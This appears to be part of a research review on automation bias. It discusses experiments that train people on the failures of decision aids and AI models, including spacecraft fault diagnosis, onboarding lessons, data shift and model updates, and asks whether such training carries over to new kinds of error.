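The evidence for the effect on taught failures comes from a larger experiment, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010) and Manzey and colleagues described more fully in their 2012 article. All 88 engineering students learnt to diagnose faults by hand, practised with an AFIRA that made no errors, and were told that it would be highly but not perfectly reliable. AFIRA then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one, and the simulation stopped once the student had accepted or rejected it.

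Nine of the 44 students who had not met an earlier failure (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only seven students. Both the earlier failure and the later one were wrong diagnoses, so the experiment tested a new case of a familiar type of failure and provides no evidence about new types.

Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those with an early failure checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify them, and the others checked 92.0%. Trust in AFIRA among those who saw the early failure fell sharply afterwards and recovered slowly as the correct diagnoses accumulated, while their checking stayed at nearly the same high level. The extra checking suggests that these students had learnt to verify and had not simply become suspicious. However, Reichenbach and colleagues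 did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the early failure also led students to wrongly override AFIRA more often.

The number of correct diagnoses before the critical failure made no significant difference to how many students erred. Among students without earlier failure experience, six of 22 erred when the failure came after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 erred when it came after 20. The researchers had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but two hours in a laboratory may be too short for that.

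Opening the right readings did not always stop students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but five had opened all of them. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

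In the experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had also opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Students who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking at directly.

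This casts doubt on the idea that verification will carry over to new kinds of failure, because trainees could learn to open last year's X-ray every time and still not take in what it shows. A course would have to teach them to compare the evidence with the AI's output, which is harder to observe than whether they opened the image. The spacecraft students also had unusually good conditions for verification, since they knew the faults well and the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis.

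### Missing advice and wrong advice

A later experiment came closer to a full test of transfer. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic fault-repair system. The system was fully reliable for one group, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for another, and failed to detect them for a third. A week later, all participants worked with the system for three hours and encountered both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault. Each group trained on failures therefore faced one familiar and one new type, and the group trained on the reliable system served as a control.

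Participants who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues also trained people on missed faults and tested them on a misdiagnosis, but here the test came a week after training, which is closer to how people would use a course at work. The different training experiences had also led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session.

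However, a wrong diagnosis may be harder to catch than a missed fault. Errors due to automation bias were much more common after misdiagnoses in general, so training may not fully explain the bias of the group trained on misses. Wickens and colleagues found a similar difference in people who had no failure training. At the aid's first failure, missing advice slowed people down and made their diagnoses somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

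A low catch rate on a novel wrong diagnosis is therefore weak evidence against transfer. A better test compares people who meet the same wrong diagnosis with and without training on misses. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, both groups had already experienced misses when they met the wrong diagnosis. 74% of the students followed it, compared with 20% to 50% in the experiments where it was the first failure of any kind.

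One possible explanation for the gap is that the transfer ratio is negative, because people who have learnt to watch for missed faults may have less attention left for checking a diagnosis. But the experiments also differed in their participants, versions of AFIRA and faults, and any of these could account for the gap. Testing the idea would require a control group that has met no failures before the false diagnosis.

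### Whether distrust spreads between functions

Muir and Moray (1996) reached a different conclusion from the Berlin group. Their participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rated how much they trusted its automatic pump. Distrust in one function of the pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to an independent component of the plant. If the same holds for AFIRA, whose alarms and diagnoses belong to one aid, people who had seen it miss faults should have become wary of its diagnoses too. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge this conflict.

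This may be partly because the two groups measured different things. Muir and Moray based their finding about the spread of distrust on ratings of trust, while the Berlin group counted how many readings people checked. Trust and checking do not always change together. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students regained their trust in AFIRA but kept verifying its diagnoses. A person may also feel less confident in the whole aid after a missed fault but check only for further missed faults, because that is the one problem they have learnt to look for.

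Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the pasteurisation task, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. Whether a failure occurred, and of which type, had relatively small effects on trust in these tasks. Lee suggests that people pay more attention to whether a failure poses a critical risk than to its type. This fits Muir and Moray's view better than the view that people form trust in each function separately. However, Lee's results contradicted the original study's findings on the stages through which trust develops, so the 1996 findings may not all hold for today's users.

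Research on simple warning systems suggests why experiencing one kind of failure might change people's behaviour only towards that kind, even when it changes their trust more generally. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. Several studies suggest that false alarms and misses affect the two differently, but researchers disagree about whether compliance and reliance are independent. In AutoCAMS, guarding against missed faults requires checking the readings during quiet periods, while guarding against wrong diagnoses requires checking particular readings after an alarm, so practising one doesn't involve practising the other.

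Both findings could therefore be right. Beliefs can partly spread from one function to another, as they did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, but this helps people catch errors only if they then check more or reject more outputs. The experiments that measured checking have so far found no clear sign that it spreads between functions, although they were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

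### Training for every function

Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course meant to prevent overreliance in general should include failures of every automated function. The invented chest X-ray course, whose examples are all false marks, would need to add tumours that the software left unmarked. The advice is sensible given the results, but none of these experiments tested it. A test would require comparing people who experience both missed faults and wrong diagnoses in training with people who experience only one of them. Those trained on both might do well on both, or they might divide their attention and do less well on each.

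Even training that covers every function may not cover every type of failure. AFIRA has only two functions that matter here, but its diagnoses could be wrong in many ways, since AutoCAMS can produce up to nine malfunctions and AFIRA could mistake one for another. Similarly, an AI that reads chest X-rays may mark false nodules for dozens of reasons. The Berlin experiments compared failures in different functions, which is far transfer. They did not test near transfer by varying only the cause of a failure within one function. Near transfer might be more successful, because a student who has learnt to check AFIRA's diagnoses can do the same whichever fault AFIRA misdiagnoses, as long as the student knows which readings to compare.

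The drop in commission errors from 20.4% to 4.5% shows that experience of a failure can greatly reduce errors of the same type. Some students still made errors. Two of the 44 who had already met a wrong diagnosis accepted the next one, and two of the 11 who had practised with missed faults overlooked the first miss in the test. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, is therefore right that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". In 2012, Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

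The review's claim about instructions has better support. Participants in the AutoCAMS experiments were told that the aid could fail, but many still followed its errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the control group received only this warning, and 80% of those counted overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Experiencing a failure had an effect that hearing about the possibility did not. The AutoCAMS experiments offer no evidence that the cheapest forms of failure-case training, such as written lists of weak spots, work as well as experiencing a failure.

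They also did not establish how many failures people need to experience, or how obvious those failures should be. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines the related question of how well users estimate a decision aid's reliability, depending on their exposure to it and how obvious its errors are. Better estimates could help people decide how often to check the aid's answers, but someone who knows that an aid is wrong one time in ten still has to identify the wrong answers.

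Manzey and colleagues also point out that automation bias develops over months and years at work, while their experiments had to reproduce it within hours. In training, AFIRA failed unrealistically often, missing two of ten faults in the misses group's practice session. A good clinical system may make so few errors that trainers would have to plant some. Trainees might then see the failures as part of the course and expect the real system to do better.

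The idea could also be tested with ordinary users of driver-assistance systems in cars. In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, Miller (2022) proposed a driving-simulator study in which one group trains only on routine situations and another also trains on extreme ones, such as icy roads and near-collisions. The training would include cases where the system reacts to a nonexistent hazard or misses a real one. About a month later, all drivers would face situations from the training and new but similar ones. Miller also planned to ask participants after the training what they expected the system to do in situations they had not encountered.

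This experiment has only been proposed, but its design usefully separates familiar situations from new ones and leaves time for people to forget. Its new situations would mostly test near transfer, which the Berlin experiments did not test. A weakness of the comparison is that drivers who have practised on simulated ice may do better on other difficult roads because they have become better drivers, regardless of what they have learnt about the automation. A third group that practises the same extreme situations with an assistance system that never fails would show how much of the benefit comes from seeing the automation fail.

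## Experiments that teach people where an AI model fails

The researchers who ran the spacecraft experiments scripted AFIRA's failures, so they knew all of them in advance. With a machine-learning model, somebody first has to find the errors, work out what they have in common, and put the result into a form that people can learn. Researchers use the term "onboarding" for training that teaches people, before they use an AI model, where it does well and badly. Because onboarding covers strengths as well as weaknesses, it can increase people's reliance on a model as well as reduce it.

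### How onboarding works

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated most of the work of teaching people where an AI model fails, and their system illustrates each step.

Researchers first collect the model's errors by running it on examples with known answers. The model must not have seen these examples during development, or it will look better than it is. Mozannar and colleagues also record how well people do the task without the model, and when people rely on the model before they are trained, because people don't need lessons on errors they already catch.

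A program then turns each image or question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that examples with similar content get similar numbers. It searches the embeddings for regions, or groups of similar examples, where people habitually ignore the model even though it does better than they do, or follow it even though they would do better alone. The researchers set a minimum and a maximum size for a region. They can also require that most of its cases, say 80%, call for the same action.

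An LLM describes each region by writing a short text that separates 15 examples inside it from five outside. The program then looks for counterexamples, the outside example that fits the text best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the LLM revises the text. For one group of road photographs, the LLM first described highways at night in various kinds of weather. The program found a city street at night that was full of cars, and after two revisions the LLM described uncongested highways at night.

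In the teaching step, users work through one case from each region and learn whether they and the model were right. They then read the region's description, with advice to use or ignore the model there. They also see how often people and the model succeed in that region, and can browse more examples. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong. Finally, they work on test cases without feedback, and the researchers compare them with people who did not take the lessons.

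This process can miss errors at every step. Stringham and colleagues point out that nobody can discover or teach a failure that is absent from the collected data. Errors scattered over many topics may never form a region of the minimum size, and a vague description can keep people from recognizing a region that the program did find.

### A rule for when to reject the AI

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) gives a mathematical account of what a user learns from lessons about where an AI fails. It assumes that the user's own skill at the task stays fixed. The lessons change an internal rule, the "rejector", which the user applies to each case to decide whether to let the AI answer. The paper treats this rule as the user's mental model of the AI.

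Users start with a prior rule, such as letting the AI answer whenever they are unsure themselves. Each lesson adds an example, the right action for it, and a radius, which is how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. The user then decides as follows:

- if one or more taught examples are similar enough to the new case, follow their vote, with the most similar examples counting most;
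- if none is similar enough, fall back on the prior rule.

For the chest X-ray readers, a lesson about a nipple shadow could have a radius large enough to cover a blood vessel seen end-on, which would be near transfer. An underexposed image lies outside any sensible radius, so the readers would treat it as they did before the course. The account therefore rules out far transfer. It also leaves out two changes discussed earlier, a general loss of trust and a habit of verification, which could affect cases unlike any in the course.

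The rule makes it possible to choose good examples by calculation. For each case in a data set, the researchers work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. A program then picks the example and radius that would remove the most errors if a user learnt them, adds them to the course, and repeats the search until the course is full. If users behave as assumed and never stretch a lesson to cases where it gives the wrong advice, the result has a guarantee:

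errors after the chosen course ≤ 0.63 × (errors after the best possible course) + 0.37 × (errors with no course)

Suppose users make 20 errors per 100 cases without training, and the best course of that length would reduce this to 10. The program's course would then reduce it to 13.7 or fewer. This guarantee applies to the data set used to choose the examples, and real users may not learn the way the rule assumes.

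Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on 150 online workers in three groups of 50. The workers answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers had removed a sentence from each passage to make the task harder. They had planned to use a real model, but its errors formed only a few small clusters, so they used a simulated AI instead. It was always right on some of 11 topics, such as politics or plants, and always wrong on the others. This pattern should have made the lessons unusually easy, since few real models fail so neatly.

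Workers in the main group answered nine teaching questions, each from a different topic. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the words most typical of the region, then wrote a lesson in their own words. The lessons stayed on the screen during the 15 test questions, eight of which the AI would get wrong.

Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote lessons that named the right topics. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something else, such as the form of the question, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. With examples chosen by an existing explanation method, 14 of 50 workers got the topics right. Workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, compared with 53.5 for the rest of their group. The score measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Workers weren't randomly assigned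 to have accurate lessons, so the gap may arise because careful workers both write better lessons and read passages better. Even workers with accurate lessons often let the AI answer on topics where they had written that it was bad.

The whole taught group scored 58.2, and a group with no lessons scored 57.6. The scores were close, but the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught group could not. The taught group did much better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Because the answer was hidden, the taught participants had no wrong output to catch, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

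### Lessons written by a program

Only half of the workers had worked out the lessons themselves, so for the 2023 study Mozannar and colleagues had a program write them. They also used real models. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs from cars, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Each condition had about 50 participants, and everyone received a card with general facts about the model, including its average accuracy.

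| Who decided | Correct on traffic lights | Correct on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after a simpler onboarding without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Person with AI, no onboarding, but with advice on when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

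Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and the trained participants did better than either the model or people working alone. But they may have improved mainly by accepting more of the AI's correct answers, rather than by catching its errors. Participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer for 25.5% of the photographs after onboarding and 16.5% without it. Mozannar and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the photographs that the model got wrong.

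It is also unclear how much the written descriptions contributed. The simpler onboarding used regions from another method and gave participants cases and feedback, but no descriptions. Its result did not differ significantly from no onboarding, which the researchers took as evidence that familiarity with the task could not explain the gain. However, the two kinds of onboarding differed by only 2.2 points, a gap that chance alone could easily produce, judging by the published standard errors.

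Onboarding made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model's explanations sometimes revealed that it was unsure, which already warned people, and because the model was 20 points better than the participants. Participants working alone answered barely half of the questions correctly, so many who rightly rejected the model's answer would have replaced it with another wrong one.

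Stringham and colleagues first checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo's errors formed patterns that people could be taught. They used a cut-off of one wrong answer for every two right ones to identify weak spots. All the mathematics subjects in the exam set qualified, as did two health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of the model's errors in health. The errors did follow patterns, but teaching people that every mathematics subject is a weak spot amounts to telling them not to use the model for mathematics.

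They then tested whether automatic methods could find and describe patterns that the researchers already knew about. A language model graded each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its grades agreed closely with a human's. The 2023 system never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions graded 3 often left out something essential, and the researchers warn that such descriptions could mislead. A much simpler method, which gave an LLM all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, came close to 4 in several settings and reached 4.47 on the mathematics questions. The problem in 2023 may therefore have been poor lessons rather than participants' failure to learn.

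Better descriptions would not raise coverage, and GPT-4o's one teachable pattern in school mathematics included only 11.2% of its errors. Researchers could cover more errors by lowering the error rate a group needs to count as a pattern. Stringham and colleagues recommend considering this for medicine and for very accurate models, where even a 25% error rate may deserve a warning. But users who stopped using the model for a whole group with that error rate would lose three correct answers for every error they avoided.

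### Predicting when the model will fail

Stringham and colleagues also repeated the exam-question study, but scored people's predictions about the model instead of their answers. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learnt the descriptions from the 2023 study, practised, and judged the same questions again.

After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures and successes more accurately. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (p = 0.0009), conventionally considered a large effect. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and those with it gained 11. But at least one participant was still right only a quarter of the time after the lessons.

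The effect is hard to interpret because the study had no control group and participants had already thought about the same questions once, so part of the gain could come from repetition. The researchers first tried online workers, but in a pilot with six people, they were confident about only two participants' understanding of the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may not be typical users. The lessons were about GPT-3.5-turbo, and all the models in this part of the literature are now old.

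The results by subject are more relevant to transfer. Participants improved most on subjects that the descriptions named. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. Six subjects in the test did not appear in any description.

| Subject not named in the lessons | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Business ethics | 67% | 83% |
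| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

A simple average of the published figures gives a gain of 31 points for the eight named subjects and a loss of about 18 points for these six. Each subject's figure is based on little data, and without a control group the study can't establish that the lessons caused the losses. But the researchers' analysis of the mistakes suggests how the lessons could have done so.

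Participants had learnt that the model does well on sociology, and they seem to have grouped moral scenarios with it. Before the lessons, they predicted that the model would fail on 16 of the moral scenario questions. Afterwards, they predicted failure on only three. Their accuracy also fell, so the model evidently did fail on questions where they had stopped expecting it to, and these failures were novel. In statistics and machine learning, participants made the opposite mistake. They had learnt that the model is bad at calculations, and they became more suspicious of it on questions that it could answer.

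The participants applied their lessons too broadly or, in the 2021 account's terms, gave them too wide a radius. Narrower descriptions, or examples of where a lesson stops applying, might prevent this. Lessons about the AI's strengths need particular care in an onboarding course, because a user who overextends one may accept errors without looking, whereas overextending a lesson about a weakness loses some correct answers.

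The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and accuracy on these rose from 0% to 63%. According to the appendix, this figure measures how often participants recognised that no description applied, so it does not show that they caught unfamiliar errors. The starting value of zero means little, because participants knew no descriptions before the lessons. Recognising that a case lies outside the lessons would still be useful, because it tells a user when to verify more carefully, but participants missed this more than a third of the time.

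### Looking for the AI's mistakes

Onboarding tells people what the errors have in common. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach a more general critical attitude by having people search for mistakes themselves. If this training worked, it might carry over to new kinds of failure more easily than a list of weak spots.

In the study, 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each review, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict with ten highlighted words that had influenced it, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews. Between two rounds of ten reviews, three groups did eight "debugging" tasks, in which they decided whether the AI's verdict was wrong, corrected misleading highlights, and then received feedback. These three groups differed only in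 the order of the tasks. A control group saw the same eight reviews as ordinary cases without feedback.

| Measure in the three debugging groups | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Changed to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Changed to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

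The participants relied on the AI less when its verdicts were right, but they did not resist more of its wrong ones. Greater suspicion alone does not explain this, because it should have made them resist both more often. However, each participant saw only two wrong verdicts per round, so the last row of the table is a rough estimate.

The choice of training cases may have contributed to the loss of reliance. The AI's verdict was wrong in four of the eight debugging tasks, but in only two of ten reviews during the test. Participants already underestimated the AI before the debugging, guessing that it got about six of ten reviews right when it got eight. The decline in reliance was clearest in the group that saw the AI's worst cases first. Training mainly on failures gives a false picture of how often the system fails, so trainees also need to know the real error rate.

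The decline may not be due to the training. For the main tests, He and colleagues compared the two rounds within the debugging groups. When they compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant differences. The experiment therefore gives no sign that debugging helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

The task also gave participants little way to verify the AI's answers. Students in the spacecraft experiments could check a diagnosis against flow rates and tank levels, but participants judging hotel reviews had no independent record of whether the writer had stayed there. They had guidelines and the highlighted words, which came from the AI itself. A critical attitude may help more when people have evidence to check. He and colleagues did not sort the AI's errors into failure types, so it is impossible to tell how many of the second-round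 errors were of a kind that participants had met while debugging.

### Warnings and unmarked errors

A general warning is easier to give than any of these courses. Lucía Vicente, Helena Matute and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often after a warning that the AI could make mistakes. Because such a warning isn't limited to one type of error, it may help with unfamiliar errors too, but it may also make people distrust the AI in general and reject correct advice. In the spacecraft experiments, many students who received only a warning were unprepared for the first missed fault.

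People who work with a flawed AI without being told about its errors can learn to treat those errors as correct answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people classify images in an invented medical task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. Nobody pointed the error out, and the participants kept making it when they later worked without the AI.

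The two studies differ in both what participants knew and what the researchers measured, so they don't show that a warning would have prevented the inherited error. But they suggest that trainees must learn which outputs were wrong, as the students who practised with missed faults did in the spacecraft experiments. A chest X-ray reader who uses new software for months without finding out whether its marks were right may be more like the people in Vicente and Matute's study. That reader could start mistaking harmless shadows for nodules even with the software switched off.

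### The same model and the same data

In all the onboarding and debugging experiments, the test came from the same source as the lessons. In the 2021 study, the researchers split one data set of passages into a part for teaching and a part for testing, and the simulated AI failed on the same topics in both. The road photographs and the hotel reviews also each came from a single collection, with one model throughout. Stringham and colleagues used the same questions before and after the lessons. Such tests mainly measure how people handle the kinds of failure they were taught about.

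Mozannar and colleagues came closest to testing novel failures, because their nine lessons left out two of the 11 topics. On those two topics, the taught group scored 70.9 and the untaught group 72.9, each with a margin of error of more than ten points. When taught workers left a question to the AI, they scored about eight points lower on the two new topics than on the nine familiar ones. Neither difference was significant, and there are too few data to rule out a useful benefit or harm.

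Workers in the simulation also could not have used the AI's failures on plants or films to predict how it would do on a topic outside the lessons, because the researchers had randomly chosen whether it would be always right or always wrong on each topic. Real models fail for reasons that may connect one weak spot to another, and people might be able to learn those connections. To test this, even with the same data and model, researchers would have to leave whole failure types out of the lessons and include enough examples of them in the test.

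## Experiments in which the data or the model changes

Experiments that change the data or the model come closest to what happens when a hospital begins to treat different patients or installs a new version of its software. Like the onboarding studies, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) took its training and test examples from the same data. Its tutorials taught people the patterns that a model used to recognise deceptive reviews, and they improved somewhat. The paper suggests that people who can spot a model's spurious patterns might correct more of its errors when the data differ, but it did not test this.

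Most experiments in which the data or the model changes record how people respond without training anyone on failure cases, so they can't yield a transfer ratio. They can still show whether people notice new errors unaided, and whether what people learnt about the old errors hinders them.

### Reliance on unfamiliar data

Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) is a randomised experiment on covariate shift, which is distribution shift in the inputs, such as a different mix of patients. People relied on the model more on data unlike the data it was built on, where it performed worse. People might be expected to take more care with such data, and Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call the result surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, making people aware that the model might do worse on some data reduced their overreliance,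 but showing them the data's distribution and the model's performance did not seem to help.

How people judge a model without feedback may explain part of this. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin) reports three randomised experiments in which people judged the model by how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. Someone who feels unsure about most of the new cases has few chances to notice that the model has got worse.

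An accuracy figure from the old data can also mislead people. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that laypeople's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. But the models that do best in one setting can be wrong on a large share of cases in another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

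Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) got a more mixed result in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Online workers either predicted whether defendants would reoffend, using two data sets, or guessed people's professions from short biographies. The researchers created the shift by leaving a group out of the model's training data. For example, a model trained only on older defendants made predictions about younger ones.

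In both reoffending tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but with the biographies they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues chose the biographies because ordinary people have more useful intuitions about professions than about reoffending. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the task and on what people know about it, so it is hard to predict from these results how a radiologist would react to unfamiliar X-rays.

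### A better team or a worse model

Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of people working with the AI to that of the AI alone. On familiar data, the teams tended to do worse than the AI in all three tasks. On unfamiliar data the gap was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks the teams occasionally did slightly better than the AI.

A smaller gap doesn't have to mean that people recognised the AI's errors. Suppose the task has only two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *s* the share of its answers that people accept, and suppose they accept right and wrong answers equally often. Then:

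team accuracy − AI accuracy = (1 − *s*) × (1 − 2*a*)

The table shows the result for invented participants who overturn one answer in five at random.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy | Team compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 12 points worse |
| 60% | 56% | 4 points worse |
| 40% | 44% | 4 points better |

These participants can't tell right answers from wrong ones at any level of AI accuracy. They look better as the AI gets worse because more of the answers they overturn happen to be wrong. Team accuracy still falls from 68% to 44%, so a hospital would not benefit from a team that beats its AI in this way.

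The rate at which people accept wrong answers is more informative. In the reoffending tasks, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so their catch rate rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at correcting the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar data. But they had also expected people to agree less often with the AI's correct predictions on that data. If people go from accepting 80% of both right and wrong answers to accepting 70% of both, their catch rate rises from 20% to 30% only because they trust the AI less, and their sensitivity (*d′*) stays at zero.

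Some participants in the experiment could change details of a case, such as a defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed, which might have helped them find the model's weak spots. They rated the AI's assistance as more useful in the reoffending tasks, but their teams were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, they were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the details that most affected the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Like the results of the debugging exercise that He and colleagues tested, this suggests that exploring a model doesn't reliably teach people where it fails.

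### Short lessons about machine learning

*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) is the closest thing to a training study with changed data. It compared laypeople who received different tutorials about machine learning, or none, and measured their reliance on a model for familiar and unfamiliar data. The tutorials differed in scope and in whether they were interactive.

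A non-interactive tutorial about one specific weakness of machine learning helped people who were good at the task themselves to rely less on the model where it performed poorly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people can verify an AI's answer only when they know enough to judge it. Professionals should have that knowledge more often than laypeople, so they might benefit more, but the experiment did not include professionals.

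Such a tutorial explains why models go wrong rather than presenting one model's past errors, so it is at most related to failure-case training. If a lesson warns that models do badly on unfamiliar data, it teaches the cause of the errors that a shift in the data produces, and someone who then catches those errors has applied a taught principle to new cases. That result would be useful to hospitals, which know that their patients will change but not which errors will follow. It would provide little evidence about errors with another cause, such as a fault introduced by an update.

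### Choosing in advance what to delegate

In failure-case training, people learn where not to trust an AI, and they trust it everywhere else by default. Lai and colleagues tested the reverse, which they call conditional delegation, where people list the cases in which the AI may act and the AI doesn't act in any others.

Participants moderated comments on social media. They searched for a word, looked at how a model classified the comments containing it, and decided whether to make the word a rule. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words and the model predicted that it was toxic. The researchers compared this with the model alone and with word rules alone, which many moderators already use.

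Each of the 240 online workers had a model trained either on data from the same community or on different data. Their rules raised precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic, above that of the model alone. When the model was trained on the same community's data, combining it with the rules worked better than either the model or the word rules alone. When it was trained on different data, the rules still helped, but not enough to beat the word rules alone.

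Conditional delegation offers some protection against novel failures without anyone having to recognise them. A chest X-ray reader who lets the software mark nodules only on standard upright images will not be misled by its errors on bedside images, whatever their cause. However, the reader also loses all the correct answers the software would have given on the excluded images. The restriction also gives no protection on standard upright images, where an update may introduce new errors while the reader still assumes the software is safe.

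Before writing their rules, the workers also saw how the model behaved on the comments it would have to moderate, so they were adapting to unfamiliar data and did not have to apply rules from the old data to the new. In a test of transfer, the workers would write their rules first, and the experimenters would then change the community or the model.

The workers were not professional moderators, although their task resembles what volunteer moderators do when they set up automatic filters. The researchers also ran a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported every comment it predicted was toxic. The forum's moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised too many false alarms. Such frequent errors are much easier to notice than failures in a few new places.

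### An update that errs in new places

When a model changes, what people have learnt about its errors may do harm. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues (2019) had participants work with a simulated AI and use feedback to learn when it tended to be wrong. An update then made the AI more accurate, but the team of human and AI could become less accurate if the new version made errors where participants had learnt to trust it.

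The paper proposes a measure of how well an update preserves the old model's successes:

compatibility score = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model got right)

Suppose the old chest X-ray software is wrong on all 20 of the bedside images in a set of 100 and right on the other 80. A reader who has learnt this in training reads every bedside image herself, always correctly, and accepts the software's answer on the rest. The supplier then offers one of two updates, each 90% accurate. A second reader, who knows nothing about the software's errors, reads 20 of the 100 images chosen at random, also correctly, and accepts the software's answer on the rest.

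| Invented example, 100 images | Old software | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors on the 20 bedside images | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors on the 80 other images | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Compatibility score | Not applicable | 80 ÷ 80 = 100% | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% |
| Errors missed by the trained reader | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Errors missed by the random checker, on average | 16 | 8 | 8 |

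Update B halves the software's errors, yet the trained reader goes from missing none to missing ten. She does slightly worse than the random checker because she puts all her effort into images the software now reads correctly, so the transfer ratio is negative. The example is deliberately extreme, since few readers learn a pattern perfectly and few models' errors follow such a clear pattern. If she had learnt to compare every image with last year's, her performance would have fallen less.

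Bansal and colleagues also tested how real models change when developers retrain them. On three prediction tasks, including reoffending and deaths in hospital, standard methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training method that adds a penalty when the new model errs on a case the old one got right. Developers can adjust the penalty, and may have to give up some accuracy for more compatibility. In his doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), Bansal criticises the usual practice of giving users whichever model is most accurate by itself.

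How much accuracy a hospital should give up for compatibility is debatable. Compatibility helps readers who know the old model well, but not new employees or anyone who never found out where the old model failed. The score also doesn't reflect which successes are lost. Ten new errors on obvious fractures would probably be easier to catch than ten on faint nodules, but both updates would score 87.5%.

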